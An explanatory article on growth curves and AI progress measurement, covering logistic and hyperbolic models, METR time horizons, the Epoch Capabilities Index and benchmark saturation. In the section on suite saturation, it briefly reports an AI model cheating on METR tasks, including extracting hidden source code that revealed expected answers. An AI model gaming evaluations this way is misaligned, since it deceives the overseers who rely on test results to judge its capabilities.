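# Logistic curves, the hype cycle and whether AI progress is levelling off

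## Growth curves and measures of AI progress

Observers disagree about whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is levelling off. Some expect the abilities of AI systems to approach a ceiling. Others believe that AI is early in a takeoff, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Both camps often argue from the shape of a curve, such as the logistic curve or the hype cycle. The logistic curve, or S-curve, grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and approaches a fixed maximum. The hype cycle is a model from the research firm Gartner in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and partly recover while the technology itself matures.

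Each reading had defenders in 2026. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to a widely cited series on AI progress in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They argued that the data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth, but called continued exponential growth plausible. By November, the worry was that progress was speeding up. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, had sent four researchers for eleven weeks to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The researchers concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so hardly anyone outside the company can judge the figure.

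In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the popular charts overstate both how capable current AI systems are and how fast they are improving. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which point to far shorter tasks than the charts imply. He does not claim that progress has stopped.

### What can level off

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities with one another. Capability is what AI systems can do. Resources are the money, chips, electricity and researchers' time that companies spend on building and running them. Expectations are what investors, users and forecasters believe about the technology's future.

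Any of these can flatten while the others keep moving. For example, Ge and colleagues suggest that the gains from making base models bigger flattened because further scaling cost too much, and that new training in step-by-step reasoning, which base models don't get, then kept overall capability rising. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain the data, and they did not measure spending.

Expectations can jump when capability has barely moved. Before METR's report on Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term to mean, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than the best human team working without AI. Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*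 that they all now thought 2027 likely, provided nobody deliberately slowed things down much. Their forecasts changed because they had learned something about AI systems that were much the same as the week before.

A fall in AI share prices or a period of disappointed press coverage is not by itself evidence that AI capability has levelled off. It could contribute to a later plateau if funding fell sharply as a result.

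### The growth equation

A single equation covers the main shapes that people propose for AI progress. Let y be the quantity that grows, for instance the length of task that an AI system can complete. Then

y′ = k · y · H(y)

where y′ is the speed of growth (the amount y gains per unit of time), k is a positive constant, and H is some function of the level that y has already reached. Dividing both sides by y gives y′/y = k · H(y). This is the proportional growth rate, meaning growth per unit of time divided by the current level. Everything depends on what H does as y gets bigger.

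If H stays at 1, the proportional growth rate is always k and y grows exponentially, as y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting level. In that case y doubles every ln 2/k units of time, forever.

If H falls to zero as y approaches some level L, growth stops there. L is the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write S-curves in general this way, as self-reinforcing growth multiplied by a damping term that starts at 1 and declines to zero. The simplest choice of damping is a straight line:

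H(y) = 1 − y/L

The factor 1 − y/L is the fraction of the ceiling L that remains. While y is much smaller than L, this fraction is close to 1 and the curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential. When y reaches half the ceiling, the proportional growth rate has dropped to k/2.

With this H the equation has an exact solution. Moving everything that contains y to one side gives

dy / [y(1 − y/L)] = k dt

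The left side splits into two simpler fractions, dy/y + dy/(L − y), and integrating both sides gives ln[y/(L − y)] = kt + constant. Solving for y, with y₀ as the level at time zero:

y(t) = L / (1 + A·e^(−kt)), where A = (L − y₀)/y₀

That is the logistic curve. As time passes e^(−kt) shrinks to nothing and y closes in on L.

The equation also gives the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. The speed of growth is k(y − y²/L), which is zero when y is 0 or L and greatest halfway between. The inflection point is therefore at y = L/2, which the curve reaches at time ln(A)/k. The curve is symmetric about this point, so the climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes as long as the climb from 50% to 90%.

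The Gompertz curve, which Sandberg and colleagues list among the common alternatives, lacks this symmetry. Its formula is y = L·exp(−α·exp(−βt)), where α and β are positive constants. Its proportional growth rate, β·ln(L/y), shrinks by the same fraction every month from the beginning, whereas the logistic's is nearly constant early on. The Gompertz curve passes its inflection point at L/e, about 37% of the ceiling, and then covers the remaining 63% slowly. An analyst who knew that progress had just passed its inflection point would therefore still not know whether it had covered half the distance to the ceiling or only a bit more than a third.

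The remaining possibility is that H rises: the further y has got, the faster it grows in proportion. Suppose H(y) = (y/y₀)^ε for some positive number ε. The solution is then

y(t) = y₀ / (1 − εkt)^(1/ε)

The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(εk), and at that date y becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve can only describe a limited period, which ends when some damping slows the growth. A rising H does not always make y infinite at a finite date. If H rises only with the logarithm of y, then y follows a double exponential, a curve whose logarithm grows exponentially, and remains finite at every date. The usual argument for a rising H in AI is that better systems do more of the research that improves the next ones.

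### A worked example

Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person 60 minutes. Let the growth rate k be ln 2 per four months, so that the task length would double every four months without a ceiling, and let the ceiling be 960 minutes (16 hours).

For the logistic curve, A = (960 − 60)/60 = 15, and the term e^(−kt) halves every four months. The task length is 960/(1 + 7.5), or about 113 minutes, after four months and 960/(1 + 3.75), or about 202 minutes, after eight. The table compares these values with those of an exponential with the same k and a hyperbolic curve with the same k and a mild ε of 1/4.

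| Months | Logistic (minutes) | Exponential (minutes) | Hyperbolic (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 113 | 120 | 128 |
| 8 | 202 | 240 | 329 |
| 12 | 334 | 480 | 1,129 |
| 24 | 778 | 3,840 | infinite at about month 23 |

After four months the logistic curve is only 6% below the exponential, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After a year it is 30% below, and after two years the exponential is almost five times as high.

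The logistic curve reaches its inflection point, at 480 minutes, after 15.6 months. Until then, task length increases by more minutes in each period than in the one before: 53 in the first four months, 89 in the next four and 132 in the four after that. Anyone who counted minutes would therefore report accelerating progress throughout the first year. The proportional growth rate, however, falls from the first day. Task length grows by a factor of 1.88 in the first four months, then 1.79, then 1.65.

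The choice of S-curve matters too. A Gompertz curve with the same start, ceiling and initial proportional growth rate as the logistic would reach about 487 minutes after two years, rather than 778.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

A chart's vertical axis determines whether it shows growth in minutes or in multiples. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, and the curve's steepness is the speed of growth, y′. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16, and the curve's steepness is the proportional growth rate, k · H(y).

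A logarithmic chart thus shows H almost directly. An exponential appears as a straight line, a hyperbolic curve bends upwards, and a logistic bends downwards throughout. The logistic's inflection point does not stand out on this chart; it is where the slope has fallen to half of k. On a linear axis all three curves get steeper at first, so early steepening does not distinguish an approaching plateau from a takeoff.

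Descriptions in words can go wrong in the same way. A straight line on a chart of log task length is an exponential in hours, so calling it "linear progress" is misleading. The word "exponential" can mislead too. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, fits several curves to the logarithms of task lengths. An "exponential" fitted to those logarithms is a double exponential in hours, which grows far faster than what most people mean by the word.

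The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale affects how a curve is fitted as well as how the chart looks. A 10% error is 6 minutes at a task length of one hour and 96 minutes at 16 hours. Ordinary least-squares fitting squares the errors, so the larger one counts 256 times as much if the fit uses minutes, while the two count equally if it uses logarithms. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the task lengths themselves, while METR fits its exponential to the logarithms, so the two fits weight the same data differently.

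### The time horizon

The task length in these examples has a real counterpart, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because most AI benchmarks (standard tests) have a maximum score, and good systems soon score too close to it to be told apart.

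METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from 1 second to 30 hours. For example, picking out a script file takes 3 seconds, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-chip code takes 8 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human times, or as a researcher's estimate where it had no usable human times. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR recorded each run as a success or a failure.

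To turn these results into one number per model, METR uses the formula

probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon (t = h), the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

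This is the same S-shaped function as before, but here the horizontal axis is the log length of a task, and the curve describes one model at one moment. It involves no assumption about growth over time, so it is compatible with a takeoff, a steady exponential or a plateau. METR then produces the growth curve by plotting each model's h against its release date.

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and there is no length at which the model suddenly stops working. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes has a β of about 0.86 (using natural logarithms), and the formula gives it a 12% chance of succeeding at a ten-hour task.

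METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses several common misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on its own, and AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. The human times are based on a newcomer with little context, such as a freelancer on a first day, and someone who knows the project would often be quicker.

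METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks (METR, 2026), but it still has few very long ones, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A chart that reaches this limit of the test could look as if AI had reached a ceiling L on what it can do, but the two are unrelated. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

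*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI systems and compares that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps and look identical on a logarithmic chart. A fast stretch on METR's chart may partly reflect tasks that happened to be about equally hard. Difficulty could also rise unusually slowly or quickly across longer tasks that nobody has built yet, which would make progress on the chart look faster or slower.

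### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure that recurs in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single ability score for each model. It combines results from many benchmarks and does not depend on how long tasks take humans. Ability here means a model's position on an open-ended scale, inferred from which test questions it gets right. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different tests.

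Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all the Cs, Ds and αs together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates. This makes it possible to compare the abilities of two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

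Unlike scores, C has no maximum. It also has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between ECI values are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

This matters for the growth equation, which is about ratios, because ability behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures across the models that had both, and found that a model with ability C has a horizon of approximately exp(3.69·C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). The horizon therefore doubles with every additional 0.19 units of C. Epoch AI says that about 5 ECI points matched one doubling when it launched the index. If the ECI rose by a steady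 15 points a year, the horizon would by that conversion double three times a year, so task lengths would become eight times as long each year.

The conversion is based on past models and may change over time. A single number also doesn't show differences between kinds of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The index could still rise if progress stalled in one area.

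### Plateau, steady trend and takeoff

With these measures, the three main views of AI's future can be described by the proportional growth rate of capability. A plateau is a lasting fall in this rate towards zero, a steady trend is no change, and a takeoff is a lasting rise, which people usually attribute to AI speeding up AI research. Because the ECI already behaves like a logarithm, the rate to track for it is points per year.

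| | H(y) | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | falls towards zero | each doubling takes longer than the last | yearly gain shrinks towards zero |
| Steady trend | constant | doubling time stays the same | yearly gain stays the same |
| Takeoff | rises | each doubling takes less time than the last | yearly gain grows |

Under these definitions, a steady trend is already very fast. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 60 minutes to more than 60 hours in less than two years without any takeoff. Progress can also slow without reaching a plateau. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight and stayed there, capability would still grow exponentially.

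Comparing two periods can show that AI progress has sped up, but showing that it is still speeding up takes at least a third. Epoch AI found a single step up in three of its four measures of capability. Two straight lines described them best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. METR's estimate for Anthropic also compares two periods. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself) reports the estimate as capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

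## Why benchmark scores level off when ability does not

The best scores on an AI benchmark usually follow an S-curve. They stay near zero for a while, climb quickly and then flatten just short of 100%. Any test with a maximum score produces this shape, even when the ability behind the scores rises at a steady rate, so the flattening does not by itself show that AI progress is slowing.

### The item response model

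Item response theory, the approach from educational testing on which the ECI draws, explains why. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question (an "item") correctly:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses for time horizons. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, a, describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when a = 1 and 95% of the time when a = 3.

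The formula behind the ECI has the same form, but it treats a whole benchmark as the unit instead of a single question. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures, and it built one of them by fitting the question-by-question version to several mathematics tests.

Rearranging the formula gives

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a(θ − b)

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 at a probability of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and it has no maximum. Now suppose that ability starts at θ₀ and rises by r units every month. The probability after t months is

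P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ₀ + rt − b)))

This is the logistic growth curve, with a growth constant k equal to a·r and a ceiling L of 100%, which is just the maximum mark. Its inflection point comes when ability passes the question's difficulty. A score takes 4.4/(a·r) months to climb from 10% to 90%, and another 2.4/(a·r) months, more than half as long, to reach 99%.

A score that flattens near 100% is therefore no evidence of a plateau in ability. Scores would also flatten during a takeoff, and sooner. A score that stalls at 60% on a sound test can be evidence of a plateau, because the test could still have registered an improvement. A fast climb through the middle of the range doesn't show a takeoff either. Ho and colleagues warn that a run of benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead, since ordinary scores don't show how much the tests differ in difficulty.

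Plotting log-odds instead of percentages removes the distortion completely only if all the questions are alike. Suppose a test has 90 questions of difficulty 0 and ten of difficulty 4, all with a = 1. A one-unit rise in ability from −3 to −2 increases the log-odds of the overall score by 0.99, but a one-unit rise from 3 to 4 increases them by only 0.61, because by then the hard questions account for most of the errors.

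### The ARC-AGI-2 scores

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The leading score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, 92.5% in July and 95.0% in September. OpenAI reported the September figure itself, in a table of results for its model GPT-6 Astra.

Scores rose by 82 percentage points in the first nine months but only 10 in the next seven. The table converts the scores to log-odds. Its last two columns repeat the calculation assuming that 4% of the puzzles are faulty, so no model can score above 96%.

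| Date | Score | Log-odds | Gain per month | Log-odds, 96% ceiling | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.48 | | −3.43 | |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.70 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 0.16 | 3.27 | 0.25 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 0.22 | 4.55 | 0.64 |

Even in log-odds, the rise slowed to about 0.18 a month from February to September, less than a third of the earlier pace, so the maximum score can't be the whole explanation. Ability of this kind may have grown more slowly, or the unsolved puzzles may be unusually hard, as in the example of the ten difficult questions. Some of those puzzles may also be faulty.

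The 96% ceiling is hypothetical, but it shows how much a few faulty puzzles could change the apparent pace of progress. Under that ceiling, the final step becomes the fastest of the three. The step from February to July is still slow, so four faulty puzzles per hundred would not explain the whole slowdown.

The early pace could also be the unusual one. A new training method, or a push by companies to do well on this particular test, might have produced a burst of progress, and a return to the usual pace would then look like a slowdown. Even at the later pace, the share of puzzles that the leading model failed fell from 15.4% to 5.0% in seven months, halving about every 4.3 months.

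Results for each puzzle would do much to explain why scores have levelled off. If strong models from different companies all fail the same few puzzles, and careful human solvers dispute the official answers to them, those puzzles are faulty. If people agree on the answers and models still fail, the puzzles are hard for AI, and fitting a separate difficulty to each one would show whether ability had kept rising steadily while scores levelled off. If a model fails different puzzles each time it takes the test, the problem is occasional slips.

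A harder test of similar skills can also show whether ability is still rising. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Over the same period, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose by 2.5 points. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 makes a general plateau over the summer unlikely, but the two tests require different enough skills that progress on the older puzzles could still have slowed.

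### Faulty questions in FrontierMath and SWE-bench

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems.

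OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on the corrected set as 98%. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* gives the more exact figure of 97.6%, or all but one of the 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch.

The 5% and the 98% refer to different sets of problems, so the rise between them is only approximate. The curve could have been more misleading without the correction, because an error in the answer key marks a correct solution as wrong, and even a model that solved every problem would have levelled off below 100%. The corrected set, with 43 problems, is still too small to measure the strongest models well. Going from 41 correct answers to 42 adds 0.7 to the log-odds, and getting all 43 right makes them infinite.

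SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check models' repairs of real software faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, the 27.6% that models often failed. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. These 82 problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that repaired every fault correctly could score as low as 84%. The true number of flawed problems may be higher, since OpenAI audited only those that models often failed.

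The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that has memorised the official repair can pass a test that would reject other valid repairs, so a score above 84% is possible but may reflect memorisation. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and the two effects can't be separated from the score alone. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

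Statisticians can build such limits into the response model:

score = g + (c − g) · σ(a(θ − b))

where g is the score that guessing would earn and c is the highest score that a perfect model could reach. On a multiple-choice test with four options, g is 25%. Epoch AI made this kind of correction for WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, before estimating ability from it. The correction requires a good value for c, however, and small errors in c matter a great deal near the top. A score of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.4 if the ceiling is 100% and 3.1 if it is 83.6%.

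Time horizons have the same weakness at high reliability. METR notes that if broken tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, it would estimate a 99% time horizon of zero for all of them.

### Linking old tests to new ones

An index such as the ECI gets around the maximum score on any one test by linking many tests. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the old test and model Y scores 88%, so Y is two units more able than X. On the new test, Y scores only 12% and a later model, Z, scores 50%, so Z is two units more able than Y and four more able than X. Neither test alone could have measured the four-unit gap well, since Z would score 98% on the old test and X would score 2% on the new one.

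The result depends on the slopes. If the new test's slope were 2, the same two scores would put Z only one unit above Y. Estimating a slope requires several models scored on both tests, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1, and measured everything else relative to it. Their fitting procedure also slightly penalizes extreme values.

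Such an index stays open-ended only while people keep adding harder tests. If a model scored nearly 100% on everything, its scores would set no upper limit on its ability, and the penalty would largely determine the estimate. But when almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

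The most important assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, strictly speaking, but defend it as a simplification that works. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the fitted numbers predict the scores with an average R² of 0.81. An earlier analysis of much the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness". Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from September 2026, analyses individual questions to find which capabilities a benchmark measures. The ECI can't do this because it uses average scores, which also means that splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its weight in the index.

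Linking also assumes that scores come from comparable conditions, and often they don't. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's neutral harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With a harness specific to its provider, the same model scored 99.9%. The difference in log-odds is 6.4, about as large as the whole rise on ARC-AGI-2 over 16 months, though this comparison is rough because the two tests may not have equal slopes. An index that mixed such scores could show a change of software as a large gain in ability.

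In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any of these scales can support claims about speed. He argues that saying AI is "hitting the wall" or "improving exponentially" requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same change in temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. This objection also applies to the response model. Someone could stretch the top of the ability scale, adjust the logistic function to match and predict exactly the same scores, but steady progress on the old scale would then be accelerating progress on the new one.

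Stretching the scale in this way would preserve the rankings of models but invalidate statements about acceleration. The best reply is that the ability scores roughly agree with a measure built differently, METR's time horizons, and track the logarithm of those horizons more closely than most single benchmarks do. This agreement makes a steady trend on the ECI more meaningful, but the ECI still doesn't measure how useful or powerful AI systems are, and its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

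OpenAI has proposed log-perplexity as a measure that doesn't use test questions. It reflects how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, or pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement in later models. Anyone relying on this measure would have reported a plateau from 2023 to late 2025. But OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning, which the measure leaves out. Differences in how models divide text into pieces may also distort the graph.

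### When the test is too short

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so saturation is harder to notice. The method still produces an estimate for each new model, but the estimates become less and less reliable as the task suite saturates. In February 2026, METR described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

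If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, few data points lie near or beyond its horizon, the task length at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%. The estimated horizon then depends largely on the slope of the curve, which depends heavily on results from very short tasks. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. The model occasionally failed tasks of under 15 minutes. When METR changed only those failures to successes, the estimate dropped to 9 hours, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

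The choice of tasks mattered even more. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at a handful of optimisation tasks among them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, took the suite past its limit. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

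| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. The lowest figure would put Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, consistent with a plateau, and the highest would suggest an extraordinary takeoff. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. That is a reasonable way to assess risk, but because the judgment relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

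METR's old task suite could not show whether progress had stalled or doubled again beyond its 16-hour limit. METR published a new suite with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the old limit, so the models' ability had kept growing beyond what the old suite could measure.

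The exact lengths of the time horizons are less certain than their doubling time. Many long tasks have only an estimated human time, and METR found earlier that about one in five of its estimates was wrong by more than a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

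The new suite also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models do much worse. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A score of zero on such a task is as uninformative about the rate of progress as a score of 100%. For example, GPT-2 and the much stronger GPT-4 would both have scored close to zero on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

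## Why early data cannot fix the ceiling or the inflection point

Better tests alone would not show whether a plateau is coming. Even with a perfect measure of capability, a forecaster who has seen only the early part of an S-curve can estimate its growth rate but not its ceiling.

Sandberg and colleagues explain why early data cannot fix the ceiling or the inflection point, using the growth equation y′ = k · y · H(y), where H(y) is a damping term. Early growth depends almost entirely on k, whereas the ceiling and inflection point depend on how H behaves at values of y that the process has not yet reached.

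In a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is 95% of k when y is at 5% of the ceiling, and 90% of k when y is at 10%. So while y doubles, the growth rate drops by only about a twentieth. That drop is the only sign of the ceiling in the data, and ordinary measurement error can easily hide it.

### Different ceilings, identical data

In principle, three exact measurements are enough to work out a logistic curve, which has only three unknowns: the growth constant k, the ceiling L and the date of the inflection point. But this works only if the process really is logistic, meaning that H falls in a straight line from the start. Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason to expect that, and they give a simple alternative:

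H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Here H stays at 1 until y reaches L/2, then falls in a straight line to zero at L. Below L/2 the curve is a pure exponential that does not depend on L. Sandberg and colleagues plot the curve for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four curves are identical up to a level of 0.25, so even infinitely many noise-free measurements below that level could not distinguish them. With this kind of damping, the 60-minute example would produce the same data whether the ceiling was 16 hours or 160, until task length reached 8 hours.

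Statisticians call a parameter unidentifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. A model in which damping starts suddenly is crude, but some real limits work roughly this way. For instance, a shortage of electricity would not affect AI capability until companies ran short.

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. In one epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, so at most a quarter of the population could catch the disease. In the other, only 10% of the small group and none of the large group were immune, so 99% could catch it, but people in the large group took ten days instead of one to become infectious. The two epidemics' case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days, then diverged sharply.

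Knowing that the inflection point has arrived doesn't determine the ceiling either. Suppose H has fallen in a straight line from 1 to 0.5 by the inflection point at y = 0.5. If it continues at the same slope, the ceiling is 1. If it falls three times as steeply from then on, the ceiling is 0.67. The data up to the inflection point would be the same in both cases.

### Five noisy points

Noise can hide the ceiling even when the process is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with k = 1, a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. They took five measurements before the inflection point, at times −5 to −1, with random errors of standard deviation 0.05. They estimated the ceiling from these points and repeated this 500 times.

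The table shows how little we can learn from such data. It compares the true curve with a logistic curve that has twice the ceiling (k = 0.90) and an exponential with no ceiling (k = 0.81), both chosen to match the true curve at times −2 and −1.

| Time | True curve, ceiling 1 | Logistic, ceiling 2 | Exponential, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
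| −3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.70 | 6.97 |

At the five measured times, both alternatives are within 0.006 of the true curve, about an eighth of the typical measurement error. By time 3, the exponential is more than seven times the true value.

The average estimate of the ceiling was nevertheless close to the truth, at 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when Sandberg and colleagues supplied the correct k. Much of this apparent success comes from the prior, which in a Bayesian method is the range of values considered plausible before seeing any data. The prior for the ceiling was uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean was 1, which is the true ceiling. A forecaster who ignored the data would therefore have been exactly right. The prior also ruled out any ceiling above 2, although the table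 shows that five such points are compatible with no ceiling at all.

Sandberg and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest, and anyone forecasting AI has only one history to work with. They report standard deviations of 0.14 with the growth rate k unknown and 0.19 with it known. If these describe how much the estimates varied between repetitions, a typical estimate missed the true ceiling by about 0.18 when k was unknown and 0.19 when it was known. Knowing k removed most of the bias but did not make individual estimates more accurate.

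*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also finds that data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve leave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling, even though the ceiling is identifiable in the strict sense. Sandberg and colleagues cite a sensitivity analysis by Daly and colleagues, which shows that a growth model at early times responds strongly to the growth rate k and hardly at all to the ceiling L. After the inflection point, this reverses.

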